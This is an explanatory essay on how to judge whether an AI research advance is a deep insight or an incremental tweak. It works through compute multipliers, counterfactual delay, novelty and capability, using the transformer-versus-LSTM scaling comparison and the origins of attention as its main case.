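# Distinguishing a deep insight from an incremental tweak in AI research

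## The question and four ways to measure an advance

AI systems improve partly because developers use more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. These methods range from small adjustments in how a network rescales its internal numbers to new designs such as the transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and underlies most current language models. People who follow the field often sort such advances into deep insights and incremental tweaks, but disagree about which advances belong in each group.

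Instruction tuning shows how the disagreement arises. A language model that has only learned to predict text will often respond to a question by continuing it, perhaps with more questions. Instruction tuning, a relatively short round of extra training on sample requests and good replies, makes the model usable as an assistant. This greatly improved what the finished system does for its users but hardly changed the computing power it takes to make a model predict text well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists instruction tuning among the methods that make models more useful without making their main training more efficient.

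The question is how much of the history of AI methods consists of a few deep insights, and how much of many small improvements. Much of the dispute arises because people measure advances differently. One measure is the compute multiplier, which is how much computing power an advance saves. Another is counterfactual delay, which is how long the field would have waited without it. Conceptual novelty is how far the idea departs from what people already knew, and downstream capability is what the resulting systems can do. An advance can score high on any one of these measures and low on the others.

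### Why the label matters

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that most of the value in innovation, including in AI, comes from many small advances. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson calls progress lumpy when it arrives in fewer and larger packages than usual, and smooth when it comes mostly from many small advances. Hanson grants that history contains big lumps, such as nuclear weapons, but sees no sign of an unusual number in computer science. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* compares AI progress to that of living organisms and the industrial economy, which improve through many small changes. If no single discovery is worth very much, no team can use one to leap far ahead of the others, and the world will contain many AI systems of similar ability. Making one system safe would then not be enough. Hanson does expect change to be fast once AI can replace most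 workers, but across the whole world rather than inside one project.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a few insights could be decisive. He and Hanson argued the point on a shared blog from 2008 and in person in 2011, and later disagreed about what the Go program AlphaGo Zero had shown. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the earlier exchange. According to a summary quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, people at Yudkowsky's institute hold views under which human-level AI is more likely to depend on new insights. If it does, one team might find the missing insight and get far ahead of everyone else with little warning, and the design of its system would matter enormously. However, a writer for the research group Epoch AI notes that where rivals can easily replicate an innovation, they catch up soon after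 a breakthrough. A discovery that saves a great deal of computing power gives its owner only a short lead if three other laboratories would have made it within six months. The dispute is therefore about delay and secrecy at least as much as the size of the gain.

### Training, loss and compute

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a language model, developers feed it text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly a token, which may be a piece of a word). They then adjust the parameters slightly to raise the probabilities of the words that actually came next, and repeat this over a very large body of text.

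Researchers then test the model on text kept out of training. The usual score is the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that followed. Lower is better. A model that gives the right word a probability of one half scores 0.69 on that word, and one that gives it one tenth scores 2.30. No model reaches zero on real text, because the next word is never fully predictable. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the lowest possible loss on their data is 1.9. Losses from different test texts are not comparable, which makes it hard to credit a gain to better training data.

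Compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) that training takes. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, and cite an estimate that such budgets have grown about fourfold a year. As compute *C* increases, the part of the loss above its floor shrinks roughly in proportion to *C*^(−α), where α is the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues measured an α of 0.093 for their transformers. At that value, ten times the compute removes only about 19 percent of the loss above the floor, which is why a method that saves compute is so valuable.

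To learn what one component contributes, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove the component or replace it with an older version, train the model again and compare the results. Gundlach and colleagues did this for several parts of a small transformer, one at a time, and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The result of an ablation depends on the other components in the model. Two changes may fix the same weakness, and multiplying their separate gains then overstates their combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues found such a gap when they combined changes.

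### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier, known in papers as the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times more compute an older method needs to match the new one. The older method is called the reference algorithm, and a multiplier means very little if the reference algorithm isn't named.

Gundlach and colleagues treat the multiplier as a function of compute, though most people quote it as a single number. If the old method uses compute *C*, the new method performs as well with compute *C*/*f*(*C*), where *f*(*C*) is the multiplier. Suppose two methods compare as follows (the numbers are invented).

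| Compute for the old method, *C* | Compute the new method needs to match it, *C*/*f*(*C*) | Multiplier, *f*(*C*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOPs | 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs | 2 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs | 4 |
| 10²⁰ FLOPs | 1.25 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 8 |

A university group that tested the new method against a 10¹⁶-FLOP run would report a twofold gain, while a company that tested it against a 10²⁰-FLOP run would report an eightfold gain. Both would be correct, because the gain depends on the scale at which it is measured. A company that scaled its runs from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP over several years would also see the multiplier quadruple without anyone having a new idea.

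The growth comes from a difference in scaling exponents. Let the loss above the floor be *aC*^(−α) for the old method and *bC*^(−β) for the new one. Setting the old method's loss at *C* equal to the new method's loss at *C*/*f*(*C*) and solving gives

*f*(*C*) = (*a*/*b*)^(1/β) × *C*^(1 − α/β).

If the exponents are equal, *C* drops out and the multiplier is the same at every scale, so the gain is scale-invariant. If β is larger than α, the gain is scale-dependent and rises with compute. The table corresponds closely to α = 0.085 and β = 0.10. The difference is small enough that a modest error in fitting either line would substantially change the multiplier at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found this kind of scale-dependent gain when they compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that read text one step at a time and were standard for language before 2017.

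Researchers also multiply the compute used by the new method by its multiplier and call the result effective compute. In the bottom row of the table, the 1.25 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs used by the new method amount to 10²⁰ FLOPs of effective compute.

A sound estimate of *f* needs training runs of both methods at several scales, with both tuned equally carefully. These runs are expensive, and nobody wants to pay for a very large run of an abandoned method. Large multipliers therefore tend to come from extending a fitted line well beyond the experiments. The other approach is to infer gains from the record of past models. The Epoch AI writer collected estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, and the error bars on those estimates ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

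Even a perfect estimate would miss some things engineers care about. Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention, which cuts training time and energy without changing the number of FLOPs, so its multiplier is about 1. They also mention RMSNorm, a way of rescaling the numbers inside a network. It saves little compute but makes training more stable, which can keep a run from failing.

### Counterfactual delay

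Counterfactual delay is how much later the field would have had an equivalent method if the original discoverers had not found theirs. A different design counts as equivalent if it delivers the same benefit. Estimates can differ simply because some people judge equivalence more strictly than others.

Nobody can run history again without a given discovery, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from discoveries that several people made independently. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called these multiples, and called discoveries made only once singletons. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of some 150 multiples in 1922. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes the usual inference from such cases, which is that discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough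 investigators turn to a problem. Merton had proposed a stronger hypothesis in 1961, in a passage that appears in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. It holds that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that singletons are the cases that need explaining. On that hypothesis, almost any advance would eventually have been made without its discoverer, but the hypothesis doesn't specify how much later.

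Merton saw that the inference is weak because we seldom know how many people worked on a problem and failed, so we cannot say how many searchers it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. He also denied that multiples make genius an illusion. In his account, a scientist of genius does alone what would otherwise take a considerable number of less gifted people. An idea can therefore be very hard to find and still have a short delay if the field is large enough.

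Clancy's *How common is independent discovery* finds low rates of multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one researcher or team. It relies on studies that cover whole populations of researchers or results, because lists of famous cases show only that multiples are possible. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests a risk of around 2.5 percent over a project's whole life. In structural biology, where teams deposit their protein models in a common database before publication, 2.9 percent of proteins from 1999 to 2017 had more than one independent discoverer.

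A rate like this can be converted into a rough delay. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea in any one year is *p*, the chance that nobody has done so after *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 2 to 3 percent, the chance that nobody else has published the idea after twenty years is 54 to 67 percent. With *p* at 10 percent, which Clancy tries for important ideas, that chance falls to 12 percent, and rediscovery becomes more likely than not within seven years.

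The arithmetic assumes that *p* stays the same from year to year, which is doubtful, since research may move closer to an idea or further from it. Choosing *p* is a larger problem, because promising problems attract far more searchers than ordinary ones. In the protein data, the most popular cluster drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. Clancy concludes that ideas whose importance is visible in advance have plenty of other people who could discover them, and that the fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. AI may have some of these fragile ideas, since Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose gain depends on scale can look unimpressive in small experiments. Few people will pursue such a method if it looks unimpressive, so the delay could be long even though the eventual saving is large.

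Researchers can observe a delay directly only when news of a discovery doesn't spread, because after publication the people best able to rediscover something read about it and work on something else. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown when he died, and other scientists made them again. Clancy gives a larger example from the Cold War, drawing on research on the collapse of the Soviet Union. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, and had asked everyone in the United States who might know the answer, before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

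One could also look for the opposite of a multiple, a discovery that nobody else was close to making. These are the most likely cases of long delay, but they are hard to confirm, because rivals who were close usually drop their work when someone else publishes and leave little trace of how close they were. For an AI method, the evidence is mainly what other groups had already published, how many pieces they still lacked, and whether they were trying to put the pieces together. That can support a judgment of "months" or "years", but hardly an exact date.

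### Conceptual novelty

Conceptual novelty is how far an idea departs from what was already known, whatever its effect. *When is an invention really radical* (Dahlin and Behrens, 2005) defines a successful radical invention as one that is novel, is unique and has an impact on future technology. An observer can check novelty and uniqueness before the invention reaches the market, but has to wait to see its impact. The paper's test picked out six of 581 tennis racket patents from 1971 to 2001. Industry experts regard two of the six, the oversized racket and the wide-body racket, as radical inventions.

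Conceptual novelty, as a separate measure, requires an idea to be new and unique but not to have impact. Requiring impact would hide the fact that a new idea can lead nowhere and that a familiar idea can transform a field when someone tries it at the right moment.

An invention can be novel even if some of its parts are old. In *The structure of invention* (2007), the economist W. Brian Arthur discusses technologies that depart "in some deep sense" from what went before, and recalls a group of American writers of the 1920s and 1930s who held that such technologies are new combinations of existing ones. *The technological origins of radical inventions* (Schoenmakers and Duysters, 2010) tested a version of this idea on 157 patents from a pool of more than 300,000. It found that radical inventions drew more heavily on existing knowledge than ordinary ones did, and combined knowledge from more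 fields. But the study identified radical inventions by how often later patents cited them, which measures impact. Its result is therefore about influential inventions, and the most original ones may have different origins. Still, it shows that an invention can draw heavily on earlier work without being minor.

The evidence for novelty comes from searching the earlier literature, but the result depends heavily on how the method is described. Almost any method has a precursor when described as loosely as "networks that attend to parts of their input", but is new when described in full technical detail. A claim of novelty is much easier to assess when it names what was new, whether a component or the decision to combine components that others had kept separate.

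### Downstream capability

Downstream capability is what a finished system can do on tasks people care about, such as repairing software or answering a medical question. Lower loss matters to users mainly because it usually improves this capability. Researchers mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers.

To credit a method with a gain in capability, one has to hold everything else constant, which is rarely possible when comparing published systems. The Epoch AI article compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although both used the same amount of training compute. This is good evidence that methods and data improved, but the models differ by five years of changes, so the comparison can't show which improvement was responsible.

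Benchmarks also have a maximum score. A method that halves the number of errors raises a score of 60 percent to 80, but it raises a score of 96 percent only to 98, which makes the same advance look like a tweak. When scores bunch near the top, researchers move to a harder test, which interrupts the record of progress. A writer at Epoch AI gives this as one reason why long-run trends in capability are hard to measure, and adds that developers can tune a model to do well on a benchmark without making it equally good at real work.

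The opposite distortion occurs when a task has many steps that must all succeed. A system that completes each step with 95 percent reliability finishes a fifty-step task about 8 percent of the time, and one with 99 percent reliability finishes it about 61 percent of the time. Several modest improvements could produce that change, which would look like a breakthrough to users. A commenter on Hanson's post made a similar point about the first nuclear bomb, saying that many of the improvements behind it each left the explosive yield at zero but together raised it to 22 kilotons.

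## The transformer measured by the computing power it saves

Gundlach and colleagues attribute more of the compute saved between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers than to any other change they studied. Their estimates of the compute multiplier for that switch range from 7.9 to 352. All the estimates rest on the same small experiments, and they differ because the two kinds of network respond differently to more compute.

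### How an LSTM processes a sentence

Both kinds of network begin the same way. Software splits the text into tokens and looks up an ID number for each, and the network replaces each ID with a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the original transformer, each list has 512 numbers, according to lecture slides from UBC (2022). The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with the other parameters.

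Suppose the network has to predict the word after "The dogs behind the fence". It should give "bark" a higher probability than "barks", so it has to use "dogs" rather than the nearer noun "fence".

An LSTM works through the five words in order and carries two vectors along, a memory *c* and an output *h*. At each word it combines the word's vector with the previous output, using learned weights, and computes four new lists of numbers. The forget gate *f*, the input gate *i* and the output gate *o* contain numbers between 0 and 1. The candidate *g* contains numbers between −1 and 1 that could go into the memory. The network then updates its memory and output:

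*c*(new) = *f* × *c*(old) + *i* × *g*

*h* = *o* × tanh(*c*(new))

The multiplications work entry by entry, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1.

Suppose one entry of the memory records whether the subject is plural. At "dogs" the forget gate for that entry is near 0 and the input gate is near 1, so the entry takes on the candidate's value, perhaps 0.9. If the forget gate then stays at 0.95 and the input gate at 0 for the next three words, 0.9 × 0.95³ = 0.77 is left when the verb is due. After fifty words, only 0.07 would be left. A trained network can keep the forget gate closer to 1, and real networks spread such facts over many entries, but the memory stays the same size however long the text is.

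To make its prediction, the network multiplies *h* by another set of weights, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

### How a transformer processes it

Before 2017, the best translation systems mostly combined step-by-step processing with attention, a mechanism that lets one part of a network draw on selected positions in a text. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues dropped the step-by-step processing and built a network around attention alone.

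In a transformer every position in the text has its own vector. The network multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "fence", it compares the query at "fence" with the key at each of the five words. The comparison is a dot product: multiply matching entries and add up the results. The network divides each score by the square root of the vectors' length *d*, which keeps the scores in a workable range, and then turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The new vector is the average of the values under those weights. For all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, this is

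attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*,

where softmax means taking exponentials and dividing by their sum.

Suppose the scaled scores at "fence" are 3 for "dogs", 1 for "fence" itself and 0 for each of the other three words. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1 for each of the other three, which add up to 25.8. Dividing by that sum gives "dogs" a weight of 0.78, "fence" 0.11 and each of the others 0.04. Most of the information that reaches this position comes from "dogs", and it would come just as directly if fifty words separated the two.

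Each layer of the network runs several of these attention operations in parallel, then passes each position separately through a small network. The output goes to the next layer, which does the same with different parameters. A weighted average doesn't depend on word order, so the model also needs information about each word's position. In a language model, every later word gets a weight of zero, because otherwise the model could copy the next word instead of predicting it.

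### Why the transformer trains in parallel

During training, the whole passage is available at once, and the model learns from a prediction at every position. An LSTM still has to process the tokens in order, because its memory at each token depends on its memory at the previous one. A passage of 128 tokens therefore takes 128 sequential steps.

Each position in a transformer layer needs only the vectors from the layer below, so the hardware can process all 128 positions in a passage together, using a few large matrix multiplications per layer. A transformer with 16 layers processes the passage in 16 rounds. Graphics processors are very good at large matrix multiplications but waste much of their capacity on the long chains of small ones that an LSTM requires. Developers can recover part of that capacity by giving the LSTM many passages at once. The transformer's advantage also applies only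 to training and to reading existing text. When it writes, it produces one token at a time because each new token depends on those before it.

*Attention Is All You Need* reported better results than earlier systems on two translation tasks, with significantly less training time. As with FlashAttention, the compute multiplier doesn't include this gain in speed, so a laboratory that rented its hardware by the hour would have saved more than the multiplier indicates. But attention compares pairs of positions, so doubling the length of a passage roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, while an LSTM's work only doubles.

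Recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which carry a memory from step to step, may not have to be trained one step at a time. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) describes a method, unavailable in 2017, in which a recurrent network learns to imitate a teacher network. As the recurrent network grew, its performance on a collection of simple stories improved smoothly and it matched its teacher more closely.

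### The scaling experiments

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes on the same web text, using the same 50,257-token vocabulary and passages of 128 tokens. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. These models are very small, since the abstract of the 2017 paper already reports one with 165 million parameters. Their final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors.

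The main transformer in the study has several components that came into use after 2017. A second family, which the paper calls the Retro Transformer, uses roughly the 2017 versions of four components.

For the LSTM, the team took most of its settings from Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, who had evaluated such networks in 2017. It used a single layer, after finding that two layers did worse at every size. It also switched off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training to stop it from memorising its data. Removing dropout improved a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

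The team also tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, separately for each family. In short runs, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven network widths, estimated the best one for each width from a curve through the results, and then fitted a line that gave a learning rate for every size. In the full runs, each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter. For each amount of compute, the team took the lowest loss reached by any model in the family, subtracted the floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the points at or above 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

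| Network | Coefficient | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

Increasing compute tenfold cuts the LSTM's loss above the floor by 14 percent and the modern transformer's by 19 percent. The original and modern transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the steeper slope comes mostly from the original design.

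The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to bring its loss down to 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. Extending the lines to the budgets typical of 2017 gives a multiplier of about 77. For the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues calculate a multiplier of 352 for the early transformer, assuming its developers balanced model size and data by a 2020 rule that later work corrected. Training budgets grew about fourfold a year, so a 77-fold saving equals roughly three years of that growth, and a 352-fold saving equals a little over four.

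### Why the multiplier grows

The formula given earlier for a scale-dependent gain, *f*(*C*) = (*a*/*b*)^(1/β) × *C*^(1 − α/β), follows in a few steps from setting two losses equal. Here *a* and α belong to the LSTM, and *b* and β to the transformer:

*aC*^(−α) = *b*(*C*/*f*)^(−β)

Moving the compute terms to opposite sides gives

(*C*/*f*)^β = (*b*/*a*) × *C*^α.

Taking the β-th root of both sides gives the transformer's compute:

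*C*/*f* = (*b*/*a*)^(1/β) × *C*^(α/β).

Dividing *C* by this expression leaves the formula for *f*(*C*).

With the fitted exponents, 1 − α/β is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies *f* by 10^0.28, which is 1.9.

An LSTM that uses 10¹⁸ FLOPs has a loss above the floor of 39.7 × (10¹⁸)^(−0.067), or 2.47. The modern transformer reaches the same value at 3.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, found by solving 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093) = 2.47. The multiplier is the ratio of the two budgets, about 26. The same calculation at other scales gives the following values.

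| LSTM's compute (FLOPs) | Loss above the floor | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 3.36 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.47 | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.81 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 |
| 10²² | 1.33 | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

The growth also shows in the compute needed to halve the loss above the floor. The transformer needs 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times as much compute, while the LSTM needs 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000, times as much. Each halving therefore multiplies the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute by about 18, although neither design has changed.

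These numbers are calculated from the published exponents, which are rounded to three decimal places. At the two loss levels in the experiments, the same calculation gives multipliers of 6.8 and 25, while Gundlach and colleagues report 7.9 and 29. The rounding is enough to explain the difference.

The multiplier also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. In the table, a transformer can match an LSTM trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs using 94 times less compute. But an LSTM would need about 540 times more compute to match a transformer trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs, because that comparison is made at a lower loss, where the LSTM is further behind. The two multipliers are the same when the scaling exponents are equal, and most discussions of compute multipliers don't distinguish them. The published fits come close to the figure of 352 only if the transformer is the model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs.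 The figure is therefore an estimate of how much more compute an LSTM would have needed in 2023 to match a transformer. It doesn't mean that a transformer could have matched an LSTM of 2023 scale with 352 times less.

### How far the lines can be trusted

An LSTM that matched the early transformer at the 2023 budget would need 352 × 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, or about 4.6 × 10²⁴. The largest LSTM in the experiments used about 10¹⁷, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the LSTM's line to roughly one order of magnitude of compute, and the figure of 352 holds only if that line stays straight for more than seven further orders. The Epoch AI writer, discussing an earlier version of the study, called an extrapolation over five orders heroic. He added that the dependence on scale might change with scale, which would bend the true lines.

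It's hard to know whether a much larger LSTM's loss would follow the same line, because its parameters would be divided very differently. The largest LSTM tested has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 384 numbers, so its word table takes up about 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters. That leaves little more than one million for the part that carries the memory.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total gain from all the methods they considered up to 2023 at 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs makes up 72 percent of that total on a logarithmic scale. To test how sensitive their results are, they made the gap between the two exponents 25 percent larger and smaller. When they kept the line fixed at the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs and changed only its slope, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent and left the coefficient alone, it ranged from 17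 to 2.16 million. The narrower range, which still spans a factor of 74, is more informative because the wider one includes lines that miss the losses the team measured. Changing the assumed floor of the loss made much less difference. The central estimate has also changed, to 6,930 in the team's abstract for the 2026 ICML conference.

A badly tuned LSTM would produce the same pattern as a truly inferior one, especially if the tuning got worse with size. The paper acknowledges that thorough searches at every scale might improve the LSTM's slope, and that there is very little research on scaling LSTMs for comparison. It also notes that researchers long thought plain stochastic gradient descent, an older training procedure, was unsuitable for transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

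Some of the settings may have held the LSTM back. Training traced each error back through only 32 tokens of the LSTM's chain, which makes it hard to learn to remember a word for a hundred steps. The transformer could learn from links across all 128 tokens. The transformers also became deeper as they grew, up to 16 layers, while the LSTM always had one. A single layer worked better for the LSTM at these sizes, but it might not at much larger ones.

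The amount of training data may also have put the LSTMs at a disadvantage. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), which studies a later redesign of the LSTM, finds that transformers do best with more training tokens per parameter than the redesigned networks do. Gundlach and colleagues trained both transformers and LSTMs on 40 tokens per parameter. They argue that training for too long does no harm, because the model passes through its best point on the way. That is only approximately true, because they lowered the learning rate gradually over each run, and a model partway through has not yet had the full benefit of the lower rate. If ordinary LSTMs also do best with less data, the comparison was slightly unfair to them.

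The same study reports competitive performance from the redesigned network. Gundlach and colleagues left out such later variants because they wanted to compare the transformer with what people had before it. Their multiplier therefore measures the advance over 2017-type LSTMs. It gives little indication of how good a network with a step-by-step memory could become with another eight years of research.

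Other experiments make it less likely that the steeper slope is only a result of poor tuning. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that LSTMs did about as well as transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, as expected of a network that has to fit everything into a fixed memory. If that is the reason, using passages of only 128 tokens would understate the transformer's advantage in normal use. Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper slope for transformers in 2021, in models of speech. But Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Bansal and colleagues in 2022 found that exponents changed little between architectures. The direction of the result seems fairly secure, but its size at 2023 budgets is uncertain.

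Estimates for smaller budgets agree better. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of past language models in 2024 and attributed a 60-fold gain to the transformer. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 20 to 50 times in 2025, for training runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Gundlach and colleagues describe their own figure, 77 times at 2017 budgets, as slightly larger than these. How closely the estimates agree again depends on which model's budget is fixed. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the published lines for the LSTM and the modern transformer give a gain of about 49 times if the budget is the LSTM's and about 220 times if it is the transformer's. Still, more than one method supports a gain of several tens of times around 2017, and that estimate requires far less extrapolation than the figure of 352.

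### The translation results from 2017

"Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al.) provides more direct evidence, in a table comparing the training compute of its translation systems with that of earlier ones. In an online debate about how abruptly AI might advance, a commenter used this table to check a claim that transformers had brought a 10- to 100-fold gain. Depending on the method of calculation, the results ranged from no speedup to more than 300-fold.

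The table gives each system's BLEU score, which measures how closely its output overlaps with human translations, for English into German and English into French. The simplest calculation divides the score by the training compute. On that measure, the small transformer is about 6 to 40 times better than older systems, and the big one is about 1 to 6 times better. But the small transformer also scores about six times better than the big one, even though the big one translates more accurately. Each additional BLEU point takes more compute than the last, so dividing by compute favors any system that stops early.

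Another difficulty is that many earlier record-holders were ensembles, in which developers train several models separately and combine their predictions. Ensembling multiplies the training compute for a modest improvement. When the commenter compared transformers with single older models instead, the gain in BLEU per unit of compute shrank by a factor of about ten.

The commenter then tried to allow for diminishing returns by estimating how much extra compute each design needed for a higher score. That gave a speedup of about 5 times for German and between 100 and 300 times for French. However, the transformer's extra compute had gone into a larger model, while the older systems' had gone into ensembles. The comparison is reasonable if ensembles were the best use of extra compute for the older designs, but it overstates the transformer's advantage if larger single models would have done better.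 The commenter did not know which was true.

The size of the gain can't be determined from the table, which has too few systems at too few scales to show how each design's performance changes with compute. Gundlach and colleagues compare properly matched curves, but their models are very small. The table's systems are at the scale people were working at in 2017, and the results are compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for that year, but also with much smaller ones.

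Another participant in the same debate would have been surprised if a clever innovation did more good than spending four times as much on compute. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer exceeded that threshold even at the looser of the two loss levels, where it cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Whether it looks like a deep insight or merely a very good improvement depends on the loss level at which the saving is measured.

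### Recognising a scale-dependent advance early

If the fitted lines are extended to less compute, the modern transformer's multiplier falls to about 2 when the LSTM has 10¹⁴ FLOPs, and the lines cross near 10¹³, below which the LSTM would be the better network. These values lie well outside the fitted range, so the crossing point means little. But a multiplier of 2 is close to the 87 percent efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured from moving a single rescaling step to a different place inside the transformer. Someone who tested both changes only at around 10¹⁴ FLOPs would have had no reason to think that one mattered far more than the other.

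The difference in slope is also hard to see in small experiments. Suppose an LSTM and a transformer both have a loss 3.4 above the floor, and each gets ten times as much compute. The LSTM's loss falls to 2.91 above the floor and the transformer's to 2.74, a difference of 0.17. Changing the dropout setting alone moved a small LSTM's loss by 0.6, so tuning could easily account for a difference of this size.

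Researchers could see the transformer's advantages without fitting a scaling law. When Vaswani and colleagues tested it on translation at a realistic scale, it gave better results and trained faster. A method whose only advantage is its scaling slope would be harder to recognize. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better, in which case limited compute would keep researchers from discovering them as well as from using them. A group that screens new ideas in small runs would reject such an algorithm as a failed tweak.

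## How the transformer was assembled and how long others might have taken

Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer mostly from parts that others had published since 2014. The harder it was to see that those parts belonged together, the more original the transformer was, and the longer others would have taken to build it.

### Where the parts came from

Attention began as a fix for recurrent translation systems, which did badly on long sentences. In 2014 such a system used one recurrent network to compress the source sentence into a single vector and another to write the translation from that vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a vector for every source word instead. Before writing each word of the translation, their network scores all the source vectors against its current state and averages them with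 weights based on those scores. When it translated "European Economic Area" into French, it put most weight on "Area" as it wrote "zone", then worked backwards through the other two words.

Attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8 when the systems with and without it were trained on sentences of up to 50 words. A system with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.5, which still beat the system without attention trained on sentences of up to 50. None of them matched the 33.3 of Moses, an older system that translated phrase by phrase. A year later Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried a simpler design and several ways of computing the attention scores.

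Attention could also work without a recurrent network. In *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016), Parikh, Täckström and colleagues built a small network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It matches each word with related words in the other sentence, compares the matches separately and adds up the results. For example, to classify "It is sunny outside" as contradicting a sentence about a storm, it only has to match "sunny" with "thunder and lightning". With 382,000 parameters, the network classified 86.3 percent of test pairs correctly, the same score as an LSTM-based network with 3.4 million. Neither parameter count includes the word vectors.

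Parikh's group then added self-attention, in which the representation of each word draws on the other words in the sentence. Cheng, Dong and Lapata had already used self-attention in a modified LSTM. Adding it raised the score to 86.8 percent, but the network still used very little information about word order. Given a sentence in which horses pull a carriage that holds a dog, it labelled as true the claim that the dog was pulling the carriage. The network also produced only a label, whereas a translation system has to produce text. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the group's four members, went on to start the transformer project.

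Other researchers had removed step-by-step processing by using convolution, in which each position combines information from a few neighbors. These networks train in parallel, but they need many layers to connect distant words. If each layer reaches one word to either side, a word needs 50 layers to influence another 50 positions away. In ConvS2S, which Gehring and colleagues published in May 2017, the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the distance. ByteNet, a 2016 design by Kalchbrenner and colleagues, spaces the neighbors further apart in higher layers. If the spacing doubles with each layer, six layers are enough to cover 50 positions, while self-attention covers them in one.

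The transformer also uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalization, which rescales the numbers at each position. Kaiming He and colleagues had introduced residual connections for image recognition, and Ba, Kiros and Hinton published layer normalization in 2016.

A much older idea resembles attention mathematically. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber, who later co-invented the LSTM, described networks in which one network keeps rewriting the weights of another. These became known as fast weights. In today's terms, each input produces a key *k* and a value *v*, and the network adds their product to a weight matrix:

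*W*(new) = *W*(old) + *vk*ᵀ

Applying the matrix to a query *q* then gives

*Wq* = Σ (*k*ᵢ · *q*) *v*ᵢ,

so each stored value counts in proportion to how well its key matches the query. Transformer attention does the same, except that it first puts the matches through softmax. The fast-weight matrix has a fixed size, however, and its entries start to interfere with one another once it holds more pairs than a key has numbers.

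Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?* lists Schmidhuber alongside Bahdanau and Bengio as a possible source of the idea. But Vaswani and colleagues don't cite Schmidhuber's fast-weight papers, which had been in print for about 25 years without leading anyone to a transformer. So the existence of the parts doesn't show that anyone was about to assemble them.

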